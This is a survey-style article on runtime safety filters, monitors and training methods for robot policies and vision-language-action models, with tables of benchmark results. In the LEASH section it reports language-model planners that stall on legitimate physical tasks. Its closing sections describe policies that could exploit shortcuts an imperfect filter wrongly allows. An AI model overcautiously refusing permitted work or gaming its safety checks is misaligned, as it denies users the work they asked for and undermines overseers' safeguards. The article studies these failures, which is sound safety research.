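Kim, Chen and colleagues argue for modular guardrails in a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They argue that training a model to behave safely improves its typical behaviour but leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors, and that a single added filter covers only one kind of danger. They therefore want several specialized checks that no command can bypass and that engineers can test and replace separately. They acknowledge that caution adds up if each check independently applies its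 strictest criterion, and they propose two remedies.

One is to pass on uncertainty as a region in space instead of a single score. Their example is a warehouse robot that has trouble locating an object in low light. A low confidence score only allows the robot to stop or continue. If the monitor instead passes on an ellipsoid that shows how far off the position could be in each direction, the motion filter can use a margin of 8 cm along the long axis and 2 cm along the short one. At an angle θ to the long axis, the margin is

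√( 8² cos²θ + 2² sin²θ ) cm

The gripper has 5 cm of clearance on each side in the earlier 30 cm gap, so a uniform 8 cm margin would keep it out. If the margin is instead elongated, with its long axis in the direction of travel, it extends only 2 cm sideways and the gripper fits. The gripper still fits if the axis is up to 36 degrees off that direction.

The other remedy is to let the plan check approve whatever the motion check can enforce. In the hot-pan example, a fixed rule made the robot freeze when a child approached. Kim, Chen and colleagues propose that the monitor instead turn the danger into a moving region around the child that the pan must not enter. The region's radius is 1.0 m because of the heat, rather than the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision. The plan check lets the robot continue as long as the motion check can maintain this distance. The robot then slows down and takes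 the pan to a spot farther away.

Suppose the child is 3 m away and walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. If the robot stands still, the child comes within 1.0 m after two seconds. If it retreats at 0.5 m/s, it has four seconds and can reach a counter up to 2 m away. When no suitable spot is within reach, the motion check reports this, and the plan check rejects the plan or refers the decision to a person. The robot is still holding the pan, so it also needs a safe fallback.

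Both examples are only illustrations, so they provide no evidence of how many needless stops the remedies would prevent. The second remedy also gives up some redundancy. If two independent checks each miss 10% of hazards, only 1% get past both. But if the plan check approves everything that the motion check classifies as enforceable, there may be no backup when the motion check loses track of the child.

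Better information may reduce false stops and missed hazards at the same time, though the evidence is indirect. *LabGuard* uses a language model to translate written laboratory rules into monitors, so a mistranslated rule can cause either error. In simulated tasks, training that model and restricting its output lowered false interventions from 11.3% to 6.2% and unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%.

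### Independence and shared information

Kim, Chen and colleagues want a guardrail to be independent of the model it checks, because a shared weakness could make both fail together. The guardrail should not share the model's parameters or training objectives, and should share as little training data as possible. Their two remedies follow this rule when they pass information only between parts of the guardrail.

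Another example from Kim, Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with keeping the guardrail independent of the policy. A robot has to pick up a red cup near a glass vase, and its policy is uncertain which object to aim for. The monitor maps where the uncertainty lies using the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of an image contributes to the output. The motion filter then slows the arm only in that area. Because the map is based on the policy's attention, it may be wrong too if the policy misreads the scene. They also concede that independence is hard to ensure when the guardrail is itself a foundation model, because models from different sources may share training data.

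Park and colleagues deliberately rely on the policy's attention. Their filter, KNOWS, uses it to tell the object that the robot should grasp from the obstacles. They found that one small part of π0.5, a single attention head, consistently focuses on the object the arm is heading for. KNOWS tracks every movable object and computes a density for each one over the most recent images:

density = attention on the object / area of the object in the image

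Dividing by area prevents large or nearby objects from scoring highest just because of their size. If one object outscores the others by a set amount, KNOWS treats it as the target and a CBF filter protects all the others. If the lead is too small, the filter protects every object, including the one the robot has to pick up.

The team tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO and added scenes in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. The comparison filter received the exact outline of one obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table shows results averaged over the four groups of tasks.

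| Obstacle | Filter | Success | Collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | None | 56.4% | 82.3% | 15.8% |
| Stationary | Comparison filter | 70.4% | 20.8% | 59.4% |
| Stationary | KNOWS | 69.3% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| Moving | None | 69.4% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Comparison filter | 63.5% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 69.1% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With stationary obstacles, KNOWS nearly matched a filter that had perfect information about its obstacle. Its large advantage with moving obstacles may come mostly from tracking them, which does not require attention. On long tasks with stationary obstacles, KNOWS lowered success from 52.8% to 42.0%, while the comparison filter did not lower it. Reading the attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole filter needs 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per control step.

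Errors in the policy can affect KNOWS in two ways. When the policy's attention is spread out, the filter keeps the hand away from its target, so an uncertain policy gets a stricter filter. When the policy confidently mistakes one object for another, such as the vase for the cup, the filter stops protecting the object that the arm is wrongly approaching.

Park and colleagues provide some evidence that the attention signal is weaker in episodes that fail, which is when the robot most needs it. They recorded attention in 80 episodes without using it to control the robot. Early in the task, a random successful episode had a higher attention density on the correct object than a random failed one 89% of the time. The collision rates do not measure how often KNOWS left the wrong object unprotected.

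A policy's attention can also help detect failures. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares how attention moves between objects with how it moved in a successful run, and stops the robot after a sustained deviation. In simulated tests of four policies with reworded commands, the monitor stopped 106 of 118 failed episodes and 16 of 402 successful ones. In most of the failures it did not catch, the policy attended to the right object but the hand physically missed it, so attention alone gave no sign of a problem.

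That does not make an outside view better overall. When Darwish and colleagues applied the same method to the robot's actions instead of its attention, it detected 72% to 100% of failures, depending on the policy, compared with 87% to 100% for attention. Combining both signals might catch more failures, but the false stops from each would add up unless engineers calibrated the two signals together. OGAM already does this with its two attention scores. It sets one threshold from whichever score deviates more in each successful run, so the 5% target for false stops applies to the pair.

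Separate checks for separate dangers are not always better either. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* compares a single filter for all rules with a specialized one on a task with a rule about the order of steps. The general filter succeeded in 52% of scenes and the specialized one in 34%. The general filter also intervened less often, at 32% against 40%. The specialized filter had the higher success rate on the task described earlier, and each comparison covered only 50 scenes.

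### Removing one layer at a time

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) tested a two-layer guardrail in simulation. They ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. A learned critic estimates the collision risk of each proposed action. The guardrail adjusts the action slightly when the risk is moderate, and a recovery policy takes over when the risk is high and an obstacle is close. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision when a simulated robot navigated a maze.

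| Active layers | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Small corrections | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Emergency takeover | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Both | 30.7% | 40.3% |

Task success changed by about one percentage point at most. In the medium maze, corrections alone prevented 26% of the episodes with collisions, and takeovers alone prevented 33%. Together they prevented 51%, almost exactly what would be expected if the two layers worked independently.

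In a second test, a simulated arm had to move an object past a wall. Its success rate over 150 trials was 95.3% both with takeovers alone and with takeovers plus small corrections, but adding the corrections raised the number of collision-free trials from 108 to 130. Takeovers fell from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode, but with the 15.8 corrections included, total interventions more than doubled.

Chen and Nan also tested Recovery RL, an older method that gives a recovery policy full control when risk exceeds a threshold. At the threshold used in training, the arm never completed the task. At a higher threshold, it succeeded in 92% of trials, but 97% of them included a collision. These tests did not involve a foundation model, and the results for the arm come from a single training run.

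In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) found a similar benefit on a real robot whose two arms sometimes hit each other. Their risk estimator uses the arm positions, the planned actions and the VLA's image features. The system stops the arms when the risk exceeds 0.85, moves them apart, and lets the policy resume once the risk falls to 0.30. The full version also adjusts the policy's actions and estimates the distance and time to a collision. Each row below covers 150 trials with a VLA called RDT-1B.

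| Version | Collisions | Success | Steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 62% | 40% | – |
| Stop only | 42% | 46% | 17% |
| Stop and recovery | 34% | 50% | 14% |
| Full, without a separate threshold for resuming | 27% | 54% | 22% |
| Full | 25% | 56% | 10% |

Adding layers reduced the share of blocked steps on this robot. Each correction changed what the next check evaluated, whereas the stacking arithmetic assumes that every check evaluates the same fixed episode. Waiting for a lower risk before resuming also reduced blocking, because the robot stopped switching back and forth near the threshold. The system still made false stops. In one trial, it interrupted a policy that was removing a pen cap, which requires the arms to come close together, and the task failed.

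*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides caution between checks differently. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm, and three gates check the task, each action, and operations that may be irreversible, such as pouring. The planner and the gates use the same written safety rules, but a separate model makes the gates' decisions. Only the task gate can end the task. The other two send a rejected action back to the planner, so a wrong rejection during the task may require only a new plan.

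In simulation, LEASH lowered the share of GPT-6 Astra's runs that caused or risked harm from 11.2% to zero. It raised safe success, which includes correctly refusing a harmful task, from 79.0% to 80.8%. The share of runs that ended safely but unfinished rose from 9.8% to 19.2%. When a slower model, GPT-6 Luna, ran the gates, this share was 11.6%, and still no run caused or risked harm. The faster model's judgement therefore seems to have left about 8% of runs unfinished. But GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check, while all the faster gates together added about four seconds to an average run of 245 seconds. Zhu and colleagues considered a full ablation too expensive, so each gate's contribution remains unclear.

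The planner can also be overcautious before any gate intervenes. In trials on a physical robot, GPT-6 Astra and three other models never safely moved a cleaver around someone's hand or handed someone a small knife. In many of these trials they did not begin the movement, although GPT-6 Astra and one of the others rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Relaxing the gates would not have helped in those trials, because the planner had not proposed the movement.

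## Training the robot's policy to work with its safety filter

Engineers usually add a safety filter to a policy that has never worked with one. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter need not reduce a policy's performance in the long run if the policy learns with the filter in place. Their proof applies to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. It does not cover real filters, which are imperfect, or VLAs, which mostly learn by copying demonstrations. The proof still helps to separate the losses that training can remove from those it cannot.

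### A filter as part of the environment

Let *r*(*x*, *u*) be the reward for taking action *u* in state *x*. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, with γ below 1. The best safe policy has the highest expected total discounted reward among all policies that never enter the failure set *F*.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter φ as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action *u* in state *x*, the robot carries out φ(*x*, *u*) and the policy receives the reward *r*(*x*, φ(*x*, *u*)). For the learning algorithm, this is an ordinary task in which every action is safe. The robot stays safe throughout training, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges on this one under the same conditions. Their main result is that the best policy for the filtered task, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

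The proof compares two equations. Let *V*(*x*) be the highest expected total reward the robot can earn from state *x*, and let *x*′ be the next state. In the filtered task,

*V*(*x*) = max over all *u* of { *r*(*x*, φ(*x*, *u*)) + γ E[*V*(*x*′)] }

and for the best safe policy,

*V*(*x*) = max over *u* in U_safe(*x*) of { *r*(*x*, *u*) + γ E[*V*(*x*′)] }

Because the filter is perfect, its outputs φ(*x*, *u*) over all actions *u* make up exactly the set U_safe(*x*), so both equations take the maximum over the same actions. Since γ is below 1, they have the same single solution, so the two values are equal in every state.

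Suppose the goal lies behind a box, reaching it earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A nine-step detour has a discounted return of 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63. Driving straight at the box has a return of 0 because the filter always stops the robot. Reinforcement learning can use this difference to train the policy to take the detour. A policy trained to copy demonstrations that had no box in them still drives at the box and gets stuck.

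The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- Every training episode starts in the largest safe set, Ω\*.
- The robot's motion and its rewards follow rules that do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change either.
- The sets of states and actions meet some technical conditions, and Ω\* is closed and not empty.

The algorithm also has to try enough different actions, and the theorem does not say how long training takes.

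The perfect filter is the least realistic assumption. Suppose a filter permits only some of the safe actions but passes those unchanged and can always find one. The same proof then shows that training finds the best behaviour this filter permits, which may be worse than the best safe behaviour. We can split the total loss accordingly:

*V*_safe − *V*_policy = ( *V*_safe − *V*_filter ) + ( *V*_filter − *V*_policy )

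Here *V*_safe is the value of the best safe policy, *V*_filter is the value of the best policy the filter permits, and *V*_policy is the value of the actual policy running through the filter. The first bracket is the value lost to the filter's strictness, and the second is the value lost because the policy works badly with the filter. Training the policy can shrink only the second. If a 6 cm margin on each side keeps a 20 cm gripper out of a 30 cm gap, no amount of training will get the gripper through.

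The second bracket can be large for a VLA trained by imitation and given its filter afterwards, and the theorem does not bound this loss.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a small wheeled robot on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark. In one, the robot had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. Both safety filters they used were imperfect. One simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback manoeuvre to check that the robot could still stop, and the other relied on a learned estimate of safety.

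Over five training runs per task, the robot never violated a safety rule with the simulating filter. With the learned estimate, it had some violations, but fewer than with either of two methods that used no filter. One ended an episode after a violation, and the other, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), limited the expected number of violations. The policies trained with filters earned at least as much reward as those trained without them. On the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter earned clearly more than all the others.

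The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. Training the fallback and the safety estimate took another two million steps, so most of the trial and error happened before the counting began. This omission is minor in a simulator but would be serious on a real robot.

### Demonstrations that prepare a VLA for corrections

Most VLAs learn from demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues tested whether better demonstrations could reduce the second kind of loss. They left the filter, which they modelled on AEGIS, unchanged. A real arm had to put a sponge into a basket or push a small drawer shut, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial. For each task, the VLA trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of one of three kinds:

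- Ordinary: the arm took the direct path, with obstacles nearby but not in the way.
- Varied: there was no obstacle, and the person steering the arm took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right.
- Avoiding: an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the person steered over it or around either side.

The table shows the share of 20 trials in which the robot completed the task, for π0.5 and for GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA.

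| Additional demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoiding, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The arm never collided with anything when the filter was on, so the success rates with the filter are also safe success rates. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every trial of the first row.

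When π0.5 was trained on ordinary demonstrations, adding the filter reduced its successes across the two tasks from 15 in 40 trials to 2. After training on varied demonstrations, it succeeded in 28 of 40 trials with the same filter. The filter reduced GR00T's successes much less, from 21 to 16, a drop that could be due to chance. On the sponge task, GR00T's successes rose slightly. Varied demonstrations raised its total to 29. The study does not establish why the filter affected the two models so differently.

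With only 20 trials per entry, a measured rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. For π0.5, the improvement over ordinary demonstrations is too large to be due to chance. The advantage of avoidance demonstrations over varied ones is less certain, with 66 successes compared with 57 in 80 trials each across both models.

Part of the improvement may have come from the new demonstrations making the policy better in general, not only better at recovering from the filter's corrections. Huang and colleagues report how often the retrained π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task without a filter, but not how often it completed the task, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

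Further tests suggest that variety matters more than quantity. When Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed, success on the sponge task rose as the demonstrations showed more ways around the obstacle. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the two new training sets still gave success rates of 60% and 50%, against 5% for ordinary ones. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A π0.5 model trained on 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task closed the drawer in 65% of trials.

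The varied demonstrations also helped when obstacles were larger, of a different type or in a new place. Both new training sets beat ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points in every case. This matters for household robots because nobody can demonstrate a way around every object in a home.

Huang and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for collecting such data. Let *p*_demo be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, *p*_varied that in the new ones and *p*_filter that of the filtered robot. With 50 ordinary and 150 varied demonstrations, and assuming that they are equally long, the training distribution is

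*p*_train = 0.25 *p*_demo + 0.75 *p*_varied

Let *d* measure how much two distributions differ, by adding up the differences in probability over all states. The triangle inequality gives

*d*(*p*_train, *p*_filter) ≤ 0.25 *d*(*p*_demo, *p*_filter) + 0.75 *d*(*p*_varied, *p*_filter)

If the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered robot's states than the ordinary ones are, the mixture is closer too. This argument assumes *p*_filter is fixed, but a retrained policy moves the robot differently and so changes which states it visits. Huang and colleagues did not measure these distances, so the trials are stronger evidence than this argument.

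### Practising with the filter that will be used

In reinforcement learning, the policy can train with the actual filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with two simulated four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter on and left it on for the matches.

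The theorem also extends to two players. If both filters are perfect and the two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, neither player can gain by switching to a different safe policy in the original game. The proof does not cover an opponent willing to act unsafely.

The comparison policies learned safety during training in one of four other ways: ending the episode after a violation, a fixed penalty, CPO, or a penalty that adapts to the number of violations. Wu and colleagues tested each policy without a filter and with the same filter added only for the matches. They also ran a second game in which one robot attacks and the other defends. In the table, arrows show the effect of adding the filter after training. A game counts as safe for a robot if it commits no violation.

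| Training | Race: games won | Race: safe | Attack and defence: games won | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends after violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
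| With the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

In the race, the late filter made every policy safer and changed each one's share of wins by less than eight percentage points. In the attack game, it lowered the share of wins for three of the four policies by between 10 and 22 points. The policy trained with the filter won most often in both games, and only one other policy was safer in the race. Wu and colleagues explain that the other policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter repeatedly interfered with their play.

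The comparison does not isolate the effect of when the filter was first applied to the policy, because the training methods also handled violations differently. The filter did not prevent every violation, since even the policy trained with it broke a rule in 10% to 12% of games.

On a real robot playing against a person, the policy trained with the filter reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and held it in 7 of 10 defences. The best of the other policies succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences, but with so few trials the difference is too small to show which policy is better. The other policies also ran without a filter, so these matches do not isolate the effect of training with one.

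### Learning through the filter

When a policy learns with a filter in place, it can also use information about how the filter changes its commands. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, did this for a four-legged robot walking between obstacles. Their filter checks whether the robot could still stop safely over the next four seconds. It evaluates 120 laser measurements at 20 future moments, which gives 2,400 margins *h*_i, and combines them with the current clearances and the motion limits using a smooth version of the minimum:

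*h* = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κ*h*_i)

The filter then needs only one constraint and can use the simple correction formula from CBF theory. This took 2.5 milliseconds in total, compared with 31 milliseconds for a program that handled every constraint separately.

The smooth minimum also adds some caution, because it can be up to ln(*n*)/κ lower than the smallest of *n* margins. If κ were 100 and all 2,400 margins were 0.10, the smooth minimum would be only 0.02. The gap is smaller when most margins are well above the smallest, as they usually are in open space.

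During training, the algorithm has to work out how a change in the proposed command would change the reward. If *w* is the direction in which a change of command increases safety fastest, a small change δ in the proposal changes the corrected command by

δ − *w*(*w*ᵀδ)/‖*w*‖²

This removes the part of δ that points along *w*. In the earlier example, the policy commanded 0.5 m/s towards an obstacle and 0.5 m/s sideways, and the filter cut the forward speed to 0.2 m/s. Raising the forward command to 0.6 m/s would not change the robot's motion, but changing the sideways command would. An algorithm that uses this formula learns to adjust the sideways speed, whereas it would otherwise keep adjusting the forward speed to no effect.

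Cinun and Hu compared the two algorithms with the same filter on three sets of unfamiliar obstacles. Using the exact formula raised the success rate from 89.8% to 98.8% on the easiest set, from 41.6% to 88.6% on the middle one, and from 6.2% to 61.4% on the hardest. How the policy learns from the filter can therefore matter as much as whether it trains with a filter at all.

On the middle set, a policy trained with an ordinary CBF filter, which accounts only for the present, succeeded in 48.4% of trials. On two real courses with 30 trials each, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of trials, compared with 56.7% and 16.7% for the policy with the ordinary filter. However, SAFTER's successful runs on the middle set took longer, averaging 28.1 seconds compared with 24.8 for the ordinary filter, although the paths were about equally long.

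Both of these studies trained small policies from scratch in simulators where robots can fall and crash thousands of times. Neither used a VLA.

### Corrections while the action takes shape

Engineers can also build the filter into flow matching, the process by which models such as π0 and π0.5 refine random noise into actions, without changing the VLA's training. The method of English and colleagues, which corrects the unfinished actions in every round of refinement, succeeded far more often than AEGIS on long tasks, but its episodes were about 50% longer on tasks with varied target objects. English and colleagues suggest two reasons: the robot took more cautious paths around obstacles, and the policy at times commanded almost no motion because the images gave it little information. If the second is the main reason, a less strict filter would not save much time.

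*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* tests a similar method with π0 on a small real arm, in more than 150 trials overall. In some trials, objects were inside a forbidden zone, and a trial could count as a success even if the arm entered the zone.

| Version | Trials without a violation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 15% | 75% |
| Filter after generation | 68% | 68% |
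| Filter during generation | 100% | 77% |

The built-in filter was both safer and more successful than the external one, so its higher success rate did not come from weaker protection. But the external filter failed in a third of trials, which makes it a weak baseline, and the differences in success were small.

Correcting unfinished actions can also cause problems. The path is mostly noise in early rounds, so a correction may distort it or trap it at an obstacle. *SafeFlowMatcher*, a path-planning method, therefore generates a complete path first and then corrects it.

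Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, put the same safety layer into both training and use. If the network proposes a step *d* from the current actions *a*, the layer takes the step

*a*_next = *a* + min(1, *m*) · *d*

where *m* is the largest multiple of *d* that stays within the limits. A step that would cross a limit therefore ends exactly on it. The team fine-tuned two models with this layer, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict how scenes change. They tested them on four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

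With limits on joint positions and speeds, π0.5 succeeded in 81.5% of trials with the layer, 76.8% when software clipped the finished actions and 75.3% with no limits enforced. For Fast-WAM, the figures were 83.0%, 81.8% and 83.3%. Training therefore brought a modest gain, and clipping did little harm without it. One likely reason is that the limits came from the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so each correction moved the actions back towards familiar ones, whereas avoiding an obstacle often moves them away.

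A second experiment supports the same conclusion as SAFTER. Ma and colleagues kept the layer in training but stopped the algorithm from accounting for how the shortening depends on the proposed step. The algorithm could then respond to a shortened step by proposing a longer one in the same direction, which the layer would shorten again. Success on a shoe-placing task fell from 98% to 3%, compared with 90% for clipping without any special training. On a simpler task with only position limits, success fell by two percentage points.

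The layer works only if its limits can be written as formulas. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) replaces the formulas with yes-or-no answers about whether an action is feasible, and reports better safety around obstacles with no loss of task performance.

### Safety as part of the training goal

SafeVLA puts safety into the policy itself and uses no filter at runtime. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes its training goal as a constrained decision process. Besides the reward *r*, the robot collects a cost *c*_j for each kind of danger *j*, and each cost has a budget *d*_j:

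maximize E[ Σ γ^*t* *r*(*t*) ] subject to E[ Σ γ^*t* *c*_j(*t*) ] ≤ *d*_j for every *j*

The developers also provoke unsafe behaviour during training so that the policy learns from it. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA with similar constraints but predicts future costs with a video model.

Budgets of this kind limit an average across episodes. If a collision counts as 1 and the budget is 0.05, the policy may collide in up to one episode in twenty, ignoring the discount for later steps. Hu and colleagues object that this makes safety a soft objective, because nothing enforces a limit while the robot is working.

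Training can also make a policy too cautious. A common method subtracts a safety cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. Suppose an attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding, which earns a reward of 1, and a 10% chance of causing a collision, which has a safety cost of 1. Its average score is 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the robot scores higher by standing still once λ exceeds 8. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticizes existing training methods for leaving safety violations or producing overly conservative behaviour. Its method rewards task progress only where the robot is safe according to a learned estimate, and trains recovery near the edge of that region. The paper reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's.

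An intervention rate cannot measure this kind of caution because no filter intervenes. In ten matches against a person, the defending robot trained with CPO broke no rules but never stopped the attacker. It crossed the field without challenging them.

### Adapting the policy, the filter or both

These methods reduce the mismatch between policy and filter, but they change different parts of the robot. The table includes PACS, the filter that brakes the robot along the policy's path.

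| Method | Policy | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Unchanged | Designed to keep the policy on its path |
| Constrained and barrier-enhanced flow matching | Same network | Moved into action generation |
| Varied demonstrations, Huang and colleagues | Retrained without the filter | Unchanged |
| Touchdown game, Wu and colleagues | Trained with the filter | Trained first, then fixed |
| SAFTER, Cinun and Hu | Trained through the filter | Fixed |
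| ActSafeGuard, Ma and colleagues | Fine-tuned through the filter | Fixed limits |
| SafeVLA | Trained with safety costs | None |

None of these teams alternated between adjusting the policy to the filter and the filter to the policy. The proposals for sharing caution between a plan check and a motion check adjust the checks to each other, but not the policy. Oh and colleagues came closest. They tried several thresholds for their learned safety estimate and chose the one that gave the most reward and the fewest violations, 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task. The two tasks forbid different things, so they would need different filters even in theory.

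Adapting only the policy leaves the filter as strict as before. In Huang and colleagues' test, the filter still modeled obstacles as ellipsoids, and the robot still failed in 10% to 35% of trials after training on varied or avoiding demonstrations. A tighter obstacle shape might have prevented some of these failures. Testing the policy before and after this training, with both loose and tight obstacle shapes, would show how much each change helps.

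### Whether the policy comes to rely on the filter

The theorem doesn't require an optimal policy to propose safe actions, because an unsafe proposal in the filtered task earns the same reward as the action that replaces it. A policy that steers straight at a wall can still be optimal if the filter turns the robot away. That policy would become dangerous as soon as the filter failed or someone switched it off.

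SAFTER's policy depended little on its filter on the training maps, succeeding in 95.1% of trials without it and 99.7% with it. The policy trained with the ordinary CBF filter relied on it more, succeeding in 76.6% of trials without it and 90.1% with it. SAFTER's filter reacts earlier, which may have taught the policy to keep enough distance for stopping. Its training also penalized corrections, which could be another reason. Cinun and Hu kept the filter on for the unfamiliar maps, where reliance would matter most.

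Penalizing corrections can reduce a policy's success on harder unfamiliar maps. Without the penalty, SAFTER's success rate rose from 88.6% to 94.4% on the middle set and from 61.4% to 76.2% on the hardest, though it fell from 98.8% to 95.6% on the easiest. A policy that learns to avoid corrections may do worse in places where it needs them.

Huang and colleagues trained their policies without a filter, so the policies could not have learned to rely on one, but they still needed it. On the sponge task, π0.5 running without the filter avoided collisions in 80% of trials after training on varied demonstrations and in 65% after training on avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. The policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had collided every time, so the new training reduced dependence on the filter but did not remove it.

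Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, so a policy that practises with an imperfect filter can also learn to take rewarding shortcuts that the filter wrongly permits. The policy and the filter would then fail together, which engineers hope to avoid by keeping a safety check independent of the model it checks. The violations that remained in the touchdown game could have come from such shortcuts or from ordinary errors in the filter. Wu and colleagues do not separate the two, and they report no matches in which their policy played without its filter.
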